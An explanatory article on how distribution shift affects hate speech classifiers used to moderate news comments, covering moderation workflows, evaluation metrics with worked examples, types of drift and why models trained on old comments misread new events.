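# Distribution shift in deployed classifiers: measuring whether a hate speech detector for news comments will survive new events

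## What is a news-comment classifier asked to do, and how is it scored?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model has to handle afterwards. Comment sections on news sites produce it constantly. A publisher trains a classifier on comments that its moderators have already judged, then runs it on comments about events that happened after the training data ended. The classifier gives each comment a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision such as "publish" or "hold". How good those decisions are depends a lot on how the newsroom uses them and on which comments its moderators had been deleting.

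### How a comment gets published

Ben Whitelaw, who once ran the comment moderation team at The Times of London, writes in *Why newsrooms are taking comments seriously again* that publishers in the 2010s came to see comment sections as a cost and a danger to their reputation. Reuters, NPR and others cut theirs back or closed them. Some publishers have since changed their minds, and the Washington Post relaunched commenting for subscribers in late 2024. Much of the cost is moderators' time. Before the New York Times introduced machine screening in June 2017, 14 moderators reviewed around 12,000 comments a day, and readers could comment on only about 10% of articles, according to Roberts (2017) in *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI*. The paper expected the software to help raise that share to 25%.

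News sites can pre-moderate comments, with a moderator approving each one before other readers see it, or post-moderate them, with comments appearing at once and moderators checking only those that readers report. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) explains that the New York Times pre-moderates everything, while the Guardian does so on certain sensitive articles. The New York Times model, trained on the newspaper's past moderation decisions, gives each new comment a probability of rejection. Moderators see the comments as dots in a histogram arranged by that probability and review samples from different parts of it. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) cites a report that, at its launch, the system approved about 20% of comments without human review.

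Publishers differ in how much they let the software do alone, as the Swiss media site persoenlich.com found when it surveyed them for its article *Leserkommentare*. The free news site 20 Minuten, which gets roughly 10,000 comments a day, lets its tool publish and block comments, and a team reviews the unclear cases. The NZZ lets its tool publish comments but never delete them. Ringier lets its algorithm block comments, but a person must check each one before it appears. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes another arrangement, used on AOL by OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers. OpenWeb's system either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator for checking, or holds it until a moderator approves it.

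These details determine how much harm a mistake does. If the classifier passes an abusive comment, the comment goes live at the NZZ, but at Ringier a person still has to approve it. If it flags a harmless comment for review, a moderator spends a few seconds on it and the reader waits. If flagging means blocking, the comment is not published. One subscriber to the Basler Zeitung wrote "Danke, Rudi!" under an opinion piece by Rudolf Strahm and received a notice that he had broken the comment rules. Tamedia, the paper's publisher, told persoenlich.com that with thousands of comments a day it could not entirely rule out such errors. Free-expression bodies worry about the same error on a larger scale. The digital-rights group EFF quotes a 2025 joint declaration in which representatives of the UN and three regional organisations warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination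 and censorship", though EFF is writing about the big platforms.

Moderators may lean the other way. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) used German newspaper comments that professional moderators had helped to label. Those moderators mainly wanted the software to miss as little hate speech as possible and would accept false alarms, because people reviewed all the comments anyway. That preference is sensible in their workflow but would be a poor one at a site where the software blocks comments on its own.

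### What the labels record

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. Abusive language is broader and includes personal insults and threats made for any reason. Calling a columnist an idiot is abusive but not hate speech. Toxicity is looser still. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely used scoring service Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition emphasizes the comment's likely effect, so a calmly worded case for stripping a minority of its rights might score low on toxicity while being hate speech by most definitions.

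Researchers do not distinguish between these terms in practice. The guidelines that Weber and colleagues used for "hate speech" also cover vulgar language, insults and harassment, which most other authors would call abuse. So readers can't reliably tell what a dataset contains from its name.

In newspaper data, the label often records what a moderator did. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025) trained models on comments from the Austrian daily Der Standard, each marked "online" or "deleted". Der Standard's rules cover relevance, spam, personal data and legal compliance as well as offensive language. A model trained on these labels therefore predicts what the newspaper's moderators delete, and hate speech is only one reason for deletion. Poynter (2017) reported that The Washington Post's ModBot tool also used a record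 of human moderators' decisions to filter new comments.

Moderation produces many labels at no extra cost, and they match the task the newsroom wants done. But a "deleted" label does not distinguish a slur from an advertisement, and comments collected from the public website include only those that moderators left up. The dataset *AustroTox* (2024), for example, comes from an Austrian news forum whose moderators remove illegal hate speech, so it contains hardly any.

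Human judges also disagree with one another, often badly, so the scores that follow are measured against imperfect labels. Five crowd workers labelled each comment in a collection from the German newspaper Rheinische Post, and *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports their agreement as 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Weber and colleagues had three people re-check 313 test labels that clashed with the output of GPT-4o, a large language model. The reviewers changed 201 of them, which raised the share of hate speech in the test set from 20.7% to 25.2%. Weber and colleagues point out that the corrected test set favours GPT-4o, because only labels that clashed with its output were re-checked. Barnoy compared OpenWeb's automated system with its professional moderators on ten real comments, and the two disagreed on four, including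 both examples of hate speech. Ten comments chosen with the company's help cannot establish a rate of disagreement.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until abusive comments in the training data tend to get high scores and clean ones low scores. Someone then has to choose the threshold, the score above which a comment is flagged, and this choice can matter as much as the model. Weber and colleagues used Perspective API to score 1,592 comments, 329 of them labeled "hate speech", and applied three thresholds to the same scores. At 0.38 the system caught 47% of the hate speech, and 45% of the comments it flagged were hate speech. At 0.5 it caught 28%, and 59% of its flags were correct. At 0.8 it caught six of the 329, with one false alarm.

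A confusion matrix sets out the four things that can happen to a comment. Take 1,000 comments with a base rate of 6.5%, which is close to the share that moderators rejected at the German newspaper that Justen and colleagues studied. That makes 65 abusive comments and 935 clean ones. Suppose the classifier flags 70% of the abusive comments and 10% of the clean ones. The expected counts, which is why there are halves, look like this:

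| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 45.5 | 19.5 | 65 |
| Clean | 93.5 | 841.5 | 935 |
| Total | 139 | 861 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive comments that the classifier flags, here 70%. The false positive rate is the share of clean comments that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 45.5 out of 139, or about 33%. Precision is this low despite the 10% false positive rate because there are so many clean comments that a tenth of them outnumbers all the abusive ones. At these rates, a site with 10,000 comments a day would send 1,390 to its moderators, 935 of them harmless, and would miss 195 abusive ones.

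Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because a program that flagged nothing would score 93.5%, higher than this classifier's 88.7%.

Researchers therefore usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so high recall alone does not produce a good F1. In the example, F1 is 0.45 for the abusive class and 0.94 for the clean class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.69. It gives the rare class the same weight as the common one, and the program that flags nothing scores only 0.48. But the average obscures the much lower F1 on abusive comments, which are the ones a newsroom worries about.

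Both versions of F1 weight precision and recall equally, which is a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Weber and colleagues preferred measures that favour recall, as their moderators did. They compared the commercial systems with a model that had been trained on the same newspaper collection and tuned to a measure of this kind by adjusting its threshold. It caught 280 of the 329 hateful comments by flagging 857 of all 1,592 comments, more than half.

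Precision has another property that is easy to miss. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

so it depends on how common abuse is in the test data as well as on the model. Give the example classifier a test set that is half abusive and half clean, and its precision jumps from 33% to 87.5% although it treats each kind of comment exactly as before. Balanced test sets like that are common in research. Krejca and colleagues started with 62,320 deleted comments and just over a million that stayed online, and they dropped online ones at random until the two groups were equal. Their most accurate model then had a precision of 73% and a recall of 69%. At Der Standard's actual deletion rate of about 6%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of around 15%. That is no criticism of the model, and balancing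 is a reasonable way to compare one model with another. It does mean that an editor cannot read the published figure as a forecast of the moderation queue.

### What the test takes for granted

All these measures need comments whose labels the model has not seen. The usual method is a random split, in which researchers draw perhaps 80% of the collection at random for training and keep the rest as a test set. This is easy to do and guards against a model that has merely memorised its training comments. But both parts cover the same months and the same news, so when a big story breaks in the middle of the collection, some of the comments on it go into training and some into the test set.

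Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, state the method's underlying assumption that the training data, the test data and all future cases come from the same distribution. Here that distribution, P, is the joint distribution of comments and their labels during the months of collection. A test score estimates how the model performs on fresh draws from P. If next month's comments also come from P, the estimate applies to them too, within sampling noise. Justen and colleagues object that this assumes a static language environment, which a deployed classifier never has.

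Yin and Zubiaga reviewed about a dozen studies from 2018 to 2021 in which researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, and every type of model performed worse on the new dataset. One neural network with state-of-the-art results on six datasets lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when other researchers tested it on data it had not trained on. Part of that loss probably reflects differences in how the datasets define hate speech and which platforms they come from, rather than the model's grasp of language. A newspaper that keeps its own site, rules and moderators avoids most of those differences, but it still has to use the model on comments written after the training data. Rajadesingan cites interviews from 2020 in which moderators worried that the software could not keep up with new kinds of removable comment that were missing from its training data.

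If later comments come from a different distribution, the old score still correctly describes how the classifier did on the old months, but it may do differently on the new ones. If a classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.69 on last year's comments and a story breaks this morning that no one wrote about last year, an editor needs to know how well the classifier will do on comments about that story.

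## How can comments change after the classifier goes live?

A news story can change comments in several ways, and an editor needs to know which have occurred to predict how well the classifier will perform. Readers may use words the model has never seen, or they may post more abuse of a familiar kind. The newsroom may also respond by changing its rules. These changes affect the classifier's performance scores differently. For example, when familiar abuse becomes more common and nothing else changes, precision rises even though more abuse gets through.

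### Which part of the distribution moves

Let x be a comment as the classifier receives it and y its label, abusive or clean. The joint distribution gives the probability that a comment drawn at random has a particular text and a particular label, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In the first version, p(x) is how often a text appears, and p(y|x) is the chance that a comment with that text is abusive. In the second, p(y) is the base rate of abuse, and p(x|y) describes what abusive and clean comments each look like.

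In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, so people write different comments, but any given comment would still get the same label as before. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, so abuse becomes more or less common without looking any different. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same comment now deserves a different label.

These definitions overlap more than they seem to. By Bayes' rule, with base rate π,

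$$p(\text{abusive} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{abusive})}{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{abusive}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{clean})}$$

Suppose 1% of abusive comments and 0.1% of clean ones consist of the same sneering phrase, which a few readers quote to object to it. If the base rate of abuse is 6.5%, 41% of the comments consisting of that phrase are abusive. If the base rate rises to 15%, 64% are. Strictly speaking, this is concept shift, because p(y|x) has changed even though the rules and the phrase's meaning have not. It seems more useful to reserve that name for changes in rules or meanings and to call this label shift. Label shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged only for comments whose text fully determines the label, because their p(y|x) is 0 or 1 at any base rate.

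### More abuse, same model

The 1,000-comment example from the previous section had a base rate of 6.5%, a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. If the base rate rises to 15% and the other two rates stay put, the expected counts become:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Clean | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Precision rises from 33% to 55% (105 out of 190). F1 on the abusive class rises from 0.45 to 0.62 and macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77, while accuracy falls from 88.7% to 87%. The model has not changed, but a site with 10,000 comments a day would miss 450 abusive ones instead of 195. An editor who watched only precision or F1 would wrongly conclude that the classifier had improved.

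A base rate of 15% is high but plausible. In *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources*, Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues studied more than 60 million reader comments from the Croatian dailies 24sata and Večernji List and the Estonian weekly Eesti Ekspress. In the peak years, moderators blocked just over 15% of comments at Večernji List, 12.5% at Ekspress and 7.8% at 24sata. Not all of those comments were abusive, so the figures are only a rough guide.

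The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay constant, as they would under pure label shift. News tends to break that assumption. *Not All Comments are Equal*, an analysis of comments from a Croatian newspaper, found that the content of rule-breaking comments varied between sections of the paper. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the abuse under sports articles and 60% of the abuse under political ones. If abuse is evenly divided between the two, overall recall is 70%. If a political scandal then raises the political articles' share of the abuse to 90%, overall recall drops to 62%, even though recall within each section is unchanged.

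### "Real" and "virtual" drift

Researchers who work on data streams use an older vocabulary. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as any difference in the joint distribution between two dates, which makes the term as broad as distribution shift. It calls a change in p(y|x) real concept drift, whether or not p(x) also changes, and a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same virtual drift. Real drift is roughly concept shift, and virtual drift is roughly covariate shift.

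"A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation" gives the example of a reader who is hunting for an apartment and wants a program to pick out relevant property news. If a new editor changes the news portal's writing style, articles about dwelling houses are still relevant. If a crisis leads to more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, the class proportions change. Real drift happens when the reader has bought a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, because the same articles now need the opposite label.

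Gama and colleagues list several conflicting uses of "virtual drift", including one in which it does move the boundary between the classes. The original definition, from 1993, covered apparent drift that comes from an incomplete representation of the data, with no change in the underlying concept. Such drift is common in comment moderation. Shekhar and colleagues quote a blocked comment that reads, in translation, "What's the problem? The person in question lived and worked under that symbol." The symbol was probably the swastika, though that is clear only from the earlier discussion. The same words would be harmless under an article about a football club's badge. For a classifier that sees only the comment, the probability that these words should be blocked, p(y|x), therefore depends on what the newspaper has recently covered. A month of articles on fascist monuments would raise that probability,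 which would be real drift by the 2013 formula and virtual drift by the 1993 definition.

Justen and colleagues count a change in the proportion of abusive news comments as virtual drift. But such a change usually changes p(y|x) too, as in the example of the sneering phrase, and their own definition of virtual drift excludes changes in p(y|x). The label doesn't affect their measurements, but when comparing papers in this field, it is safer to rely on the formula than on the term "virtual".

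Gama and colleagues also write that only real drift makes the old model obsolete. That would be true if the model had learned the right label for every possible comment, but no model trained on one newspaper's archive has.

### Five cases

**A new disease name.** *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives "long covid" as an example of a new term for a new thing. Nobody could have written the comment "My sister has long covid and her doctor doesn't believe her" before 2020, but the old rules would have allowed it. Only p(x) has changed, so this is a nearly pure covariate shift. It is unlikely to stay that way, since outbreaks also bring anger at whoever people blame for them. *Hatevolution* notes that certain terms aimed at Asian communities became more offensive during the pandemic, so the right label for comments using those terms may have changed too.

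"Gammon" is a kind of ham in British English, and it has also become a political insult. Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe how the word gained a meaning, moved into political discussion and turned negative at the same time. If x is the single word, this is concept shift, because a comment containing it is now more likely to be abusive. If x is the whole comment, this is mostly covariate shift. "Gammon and chips for tea" is still harmless. "Typical gammon, moaning about Europe" is abusive, but hardly anyone would have written it before the insult existed, so it had no earlier label that could change. Either description can be right, depending on how the model represents text. A model that counts single words faces concept shift, while one that reads whole sentences has at least some chance of separating the two uses.

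Words can gain or lose an offensive meaning quickly. In *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues searched for words that had done so between 2019 and 2020.

**An editor tightens the rules.** Readers write the same kinds of comments as before, but some are no longer allowed. This is concept shift with p(x) unchanged, at least until readers notice. Suppose the new rule bans 40 previously acceptable comments in the original 1,000, raising the number of bannable comments from 65 to 105. The classifier has not changed, so it flags the same 139 comments as before. If those include 10% of the 40, the same rate as for clean comments generally, it now catches 49.5 of the 105. Recall drops from 70% to 47%, and precision rises from 33% to 36%. The real drop in recall might be smaller, because newly banned comments are probably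 borderline ones that the classifier flags more than 10% of the time.

Shekhar and colleagues come close to documenting such a change. Blocking rates at all three of their outlets rose over the years, most sharply at Večernji List from 2013 and at 24sata from 2016, where moderators had previously blocked very little. The number of comments per article did not follow the same pattern, which counts against a sudden influx of trolls. Shekhar and colleagues think the most likely cause is a change in moderation policy, with newspapers paying more attention to moderation and applying their rules more strictly. They infer this from the curves and don't cite a dated change in the rules. They trained only on comments from 2019 because they thought the earlier years probably held many comments that moderators had let through but would now block.

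The reasons that 24sata's moderators recorded for blocking comments also changed. In the comments that Shekhar and colleagues tested for each year, the rule covering advertising, spam and off-topic posts accounted for 31% of blocked comments in 2017, 1% in 2018 and 48% in 2019. A change in how moderators categorized comments seems more likely than a near-disappearance of such posts in 2018. That change would make a model trained to predict the specific rule less accurate, even if readers kept posting the same kinds of comments.

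Moderators' ordinary inconsistency can look like a rule change. Shekhar and colleagues asked 24sata's moderators to review 244 blocked comments that the researchers' classifier would have allowed, and this time the moderators allowed 120 of them. These comments were harder to judge than most, so half is not the general rate of reversal. But when the same comment gets different labels on two dates, the policy may not have changed.

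Suppose a group organises a raid on one article, adding 100 abusive comments to the usual 1,000, of which 65 are abusive. Now 165 of 1,100 comments are abusive, so the base rate is 15%, as in the table above. The classifier would still catch 70% of the abuse if the raiders wrote like other abusive commenters, but raiders are more likely to share slogans and in-jokes. If it catches only 20% of their comments, overall recall falls to 40%, while precision rises from 33% to 41%. In this case p(y), p(x) and p(x|y) all change within an hour.

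A small number of people can change the mix of comments. *Trollthrottle* (2020), which proposes limiting how many comments each person can post, cites an investigation of supposed bots that found many were real people posting well over 150 divisive political messages a day.

Raids also expose a weakness in the labels. Večernji List forbids readers to use more than one account, and moderators cited this rule for more than half of the blocked comments in the 2019 data that Shekhar and colleagues used for training. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable from one account and forbidden from another. If a raid uses duplicate accounts, moderators block a larger share of the comments with a given wording. For a model that uses only text, this is concept shift, even though the rule has not changed.

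**Readers change their spelling.** Once a slur gets a comment blocked, people who want to post it put a digit or a full stop in the middle. Any moderator would give "id1ot" the same label as "idiot", so this is covariate shift. It isn't label shift, even if the amount of abuse also changes, because abusive comments now look different. Unlike other shifts, this one happens because the classifier, or a word list like the 185 blacklisted words that 24sata's moderators use, succeeds in blocking abuse. Shekhar and colleagues mention evasion as one possible reason for the changes they saw over time, alongside new topics and moderators changing their criteria, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

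The disease name, the new rule and the respelled slur are each close to a single type of shift, though they may not stay that way. A raid changes several things at once, as did the new meaning of "gammon". Di Bonaventura and colleagues call shifts in meaning, topic and polarity "notoriously difficult to disentangle" and measure their combined effect instead. Without labels for the new comments, nobody can tell some types of shift apart. The types still matter because their remedies differ. A changed rule calls for new labels on old comments, for instance, while a respelled slur calls for new comments.

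### Sudden, slow and recurring changes

Gama and colleagues also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift is a switch from one state to another, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. In incremental drift, the data pass through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Gradual drift, confusingly, means that the old and new states alternate for a while before the new one takes over. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns.

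A raid or a terrorist attack changes comments suddenly. Respelling mostly changes them gradually, since each trick works until the filter can detect it. A new rule officially takes effect at once, but moderation probably changes gradually because some moderators will keep applying the old rule from habit. Elections and football tournaments recur, so a full year of training data is more likely to include them.

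Gama and colleagues do not count outliers, which are one-off random deviations, as drift that needs adaptation. A story that fills the comments for two weeks and then vanishes may well be an outlier in a five-year series. Retraining on it could be wasted effort, but moderators still have to handle the comments during those two weeks.

### What news events do to the amount of hate

Such surges vary a lot in how long they last and whom they target. In *Offline events and online hate*, Lupu, Sear and colleagues (2023) collected 59 million English-language posts from 1,150 online hate communities on Facebook, Instagram, VKontakte, Gab, Telegram and 4Chan between June 2019 and December 2020. Four annotators labelled 31,323 posts for seven kinds of hate speech, such as racism and antisemitism, and the researchers trained one model for each kind to label the rest. For each of the largest jumps in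 hate speech, they read 500 hateful posts from around that time to see what had set it off.

After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, religious hate rose by 90% and antisemitism by 65%. A refugee crisis on the Turkish-Greek border soon afterwards raised anti-immigrant hate but had little effect on other kinds. After the murder of George Floyd on 25 May, racist hate was up by 250% by early June. Hate over sexual orientation and gender identity rose by 75% in the same period and antisemitism by 40%, although neither had any obvious connection with the event. Around the US election in November, hate over sexual orientation and gender identity more than doubled, while racist hate, still high from the summer, barely changed.

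The first two surges faded fairly quickly, but racist hate was still about double its earlier level at the end of 2020. GW Today's *GW Study* quotes Lupu saying in early 2023 that hate in these communities had not returned to its level before the murder. The size of the reaction is also hard to predict. When police in Louisville shot Breonna Taylor in March 2020, the same communities said comparatively little. Lupu and colleagues suspect that media attention explains part of the difference, but they say their design can't establish causation.

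The number of hateful posts can rise while their base rate falls. The share of hateful posts went up in the early days of the protests over Floyd's death, but it went down around the election because other posts increased even faster. Over the whole period, daily posts grew from about 60,000 to 100,000 and hateful ones from about 20,000 to 25,000, so the share fell from roughly a third to a quarter. An event can also prompt sympathy. *Solidarity and strife after the Atlanta spa shootings* scored 708,933 tweets on a single scale from solidarity to racist speech, a design that makes sense only if researchers expect both.

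These figures don't transfer directly to a newspaper. Lupu and colleagues chose communities because they were already hateful, and a comment section has a different public and, usually, moderators. The counts also come from classifiers. Lupu and colleagues report accuracies between 91.7% and 98.3%, but accuracy overstates how well a model detects hate when most posts are harmless. People checked the output and found it reliable, but a model that missed new kinds of hate would still understate a surge just as it began. The direction of the largest changes is probably right, since only a very bad classifier would produce a false rise of 250%, but the smaller percentages are less reliable.

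## Why does a model trained on old comments misread a new event?

A model can miss new kinds of hate just as a surge begins because it has learned only from old comments. In training, it learned which features, many of them words, went with abuse in those comments. A new event can make those words useless or misleading as signs of abuse.

### One classifier, two comments

A word-weight classifier adds up a number for each word in a comment. One standard recipe, naive Bayes, gets these weights by counting how much more often each word appears in abusive comments than in clean ones:

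$$z = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{w} \ln\frac{p(w \mid \text{abusive})}{p(w \mid \text{clean})}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is Bayes' rule from the previous section with one extra assumption, that words occur independently of each other within each class. At a base rate of 6.5%, the first term is −2.7. Suppose a newspaper's archive ends in 2019 and contains these words at these invented rates:

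| Word | In abusive comments | In clean comments | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| refugees | 5% | 1% | 1.6 |
| parasites | 1.1% | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| deport | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| virus | 0.11% | 0.2% | −0.6 |
| Chinese | 0.3% | 0.4% | −0.3 |
| bateaters | never | never | none |

All other words have a weight of zero. The classifier flags any comment that scores above 0.5, which happens when z is above zero. In 2019, a reader writes "Refugees are parasites, deport them all". For this comment, z is −2.7 + 1.6 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 2.8, which gives a score of 0.94, so the classifier flags it.

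In spring 2020 another reader writes "The bateaters gave us this virus, deport the Chinese". The sum is −2.7 − 0.6 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −2.1 and the score is 0.11, so the comment passes. The insult adds nothing to the score because the archive doesn't contain it, and only "deport" still raises it. "Virus" lowers the score because readers used to write it under articles about flu jabs and computers, and "Chinese" lowers it because it mostly came up in connection with trade and restaurants.

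The missing word, "bateaters", accounts for more of the error than the two misleading weights. Setting those two weights to zero would raise the score only to 0.23, while giving "bateaters" the same weight as "parasites" would alone raise it to 0.57, which is over the threshold. But the classifier can only learn that weight from labelled comments that contain the word, and there are none on the first day.

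### New words

Newer models split unknown words into pieces instead of dropping them. One example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. BERT takes the pieces from a fixed list, so "Bateaters" might become "bat", "eat" and "ers". The model can then process the word, but it learned those pieces from texts about animals and food.

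Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how often an unfamiliar word changes a model's label. They took 341 labelled sentences and replaced one word in each with a term coined between 2020 and 2023, keeping the meaning the same. A model that labels the two versions differently must be wrong about one of them. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9.4%, and Perspective API, which also had the best macro-F1, for 2.9%. Words built from existing ones, such as "doomscrolling", changed the label more often on average than other new terms did. This is consistent with the familiar parts misleading the models, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the new words were mostly ordinary vocabulary. A new slur is probably harder to classify, because it may be the only abusive word in its sentence.

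*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that word lists also go out of date as slurs change, so they miss new abuse and flag harmless comments.

### Group names as a shortcut

In the table, "refugees" has a weight of 1.6, even though the word isn't abusive, because it appeared so often in abusive comments. The classifier therefore gives the comment "Don't deport the refugees" a score of 0.60 and flags it.

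Kennedy, Jin and colleagues measured this effect in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). They trained models on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and then ran them on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". Apart from quotations, the articles contained no hate speech, so the models should have flagged almost none. BERT flagged 22% of the articles and a word-count model flagged 24%, so using whole sentences hardly helped.

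Deleting 25 such group names from all the texts cut BERT's false-alarm rate to 10%, but its F1 on hateful Gab posts fell from 67.9 to 63.4, because the names also appear in real hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues did better by keeping the names and penalising the model during training for relying on them. The strongest penalty also cut the false-alarm rate to 10%, with an F1 of 66.7. These rates were measured on articles chosen because they contain the names, so they overstate what a newspaper would see on an average day, though they may be closer when one of those groups is in the news. The false-alarm rate also depends on the training data. BERT trained on posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront flagged only 8% of a similar set of articles.

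Commercial detectors have shown the same fault more recently. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, found that industrial and academic models gave text a higher hate score just for naming certain groups. They warn that the models may also flag posts expressing anger at hate speech.

The shortcut also makes the classifier miss hate when an event brings a new target. If the virus comment had been about refugees instead of the Chinese, the toy classifier would have given it 0.45 instead of 0.11. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) reports that classifiers trained on hate towards one group do poorly on hate towards others, especially across categories such as race and religion. Missed hate may also be harder to fix than false alarms. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a test of large language models, the differences between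 groups in false alarms nearly disappeared once the wording was the same for every group, but the differences in missed hate remained.

Group names are the best-studied case of lexical overfitting, in which a model relies on words that happened to accompany the label. In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the performance a classifier loses on a new dataset to such chance links. Earlier remedies made the model discount a predefined list of words, which experts had to keep updating by hand. An expert in 2019 would have had little reason to add "virus" to that list. News events bring new people, places and groups to prominence, and Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, found that performance drops most over time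 on tasks centred on named entities and events.

### Words whose meaning has moved

Some words gain an insulting sense and keep the old one. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) filtered more than 20,000 candidates down to 19 such English words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A word-weight classifier has only one weight for "snowflake". If it learned that weight from articles about winter, it misses the insult, and if it learned it from political quarrels, it penalizes harmless comments about the weather. A model that reads the whole sentence should do better, but Franzese and colleagues point out that people who use these words as insults often exploit the ambiguity.

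It is hard to say how much this harms performance in practice. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models got worse at identifying hateful posts over the years and better at identifying harmless ones. For example, mT0-large's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" as ham.

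A change in the base rate, the share of posts that are hateful, would produce the same pattern, and the paper's results contain evidence of such a change. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and the F1 of such a model depends only on the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 29% in 2022. Holding mT0-large's recall and false positive rate at their 2017 values and changing only the base rate gives F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.63 for 2022, which match its actual scores. The base rate can therefore explain those scores without any change in what words mean. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The change in base rate alone would have lowered it to about 0.63, so language change may explain the small remaining drop.

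The mechanism is surely real, but the evidence for it is mainly examples. McGillivray and colleagues built changes in word meaning into a system trained on 2019 data and concluded that such a system can do well without the newest training comments.

### Comments that need the article

One reader wrote "this is great, an example to others" under a headline about neighbours who had beaten a suspected car thief to death. The same words would be kind under a report about a school garden. The comment comes from *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022). Pérez, Luque and colleagues collected Twitter replies to five Argentine news outlets for a year from March 2020, kept articles that mentioned the pandemic or related terms, and had people label 56,869 replies.

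They then trained a Spanish version of BERT on three kinds of input. F1 on hateful replies was 65.5 with the reply alone, 69.7 with the outlet's tweet added, and 68.1 with both the tweet and the article's text added. The abstract reports the 4.2-point gain as macro-F1, but macro-F1 rose by 2.4 points. Context helped most in detecting hate against people accused of crimes, where F1 rose by 17 points.

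Other researchers found a much smaller effect. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), seeing the previous comment and the discussion title changed people's judgement of only 5.2% of comments, and adding that context didn't measurably improve any classifier. Sampling probably explains part of the disagreement, because the 2020 study drew comments at random, while Pérez and colleagues picked articles that had already attracted at least two replies containing slurs or similar expressions. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) supports this explanation. It found that Perspective API made larger errors on posts whose toxicity depended on the post before them, and an improvement on those posts can easily be too small to notice in an average over all comments.

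A newsroom whose classifier reads only the comment should therefore expect trouble mainly on stories that invite readers to celebrate or mock someone's misfortune. Giving the classifier the article as well may not be enough when the event is unprecedented, because the article will also contain unfamiliar words. Pérez and colleagues tested on articles that the model hadn't seen, but these came from the same year of pandemic coverage as the training articles.

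### High confidence on unfamiliar text

The toy classifier can give a confident score to a comment unlike anything in its training data. If none of the comment's words are in its vocabulary, the score depends only on the starting value of −2.7 and comes to about 0.06. Read as a probability, that means the comment is 94% likely to be clean. An ordinary comment about the weather gets the same score.

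Repeating a phrase can also make the classifier more confident without giving it any new information. If a reader writes "Chinese virus" twice and the classifier counts both uses, z drops to −4.5 and the score to 0.01. The classifier then assigns the comment a 99% probability of being clean because of two words that meant something else in the archive.

BERT represents a comment in far more detail, but its last step is similar. It multiplies learned features by weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. No score on that scale indicates that the comment is of a kind the model has never seen. Only a test can show how often a particular model is confidently wrong about a new event.

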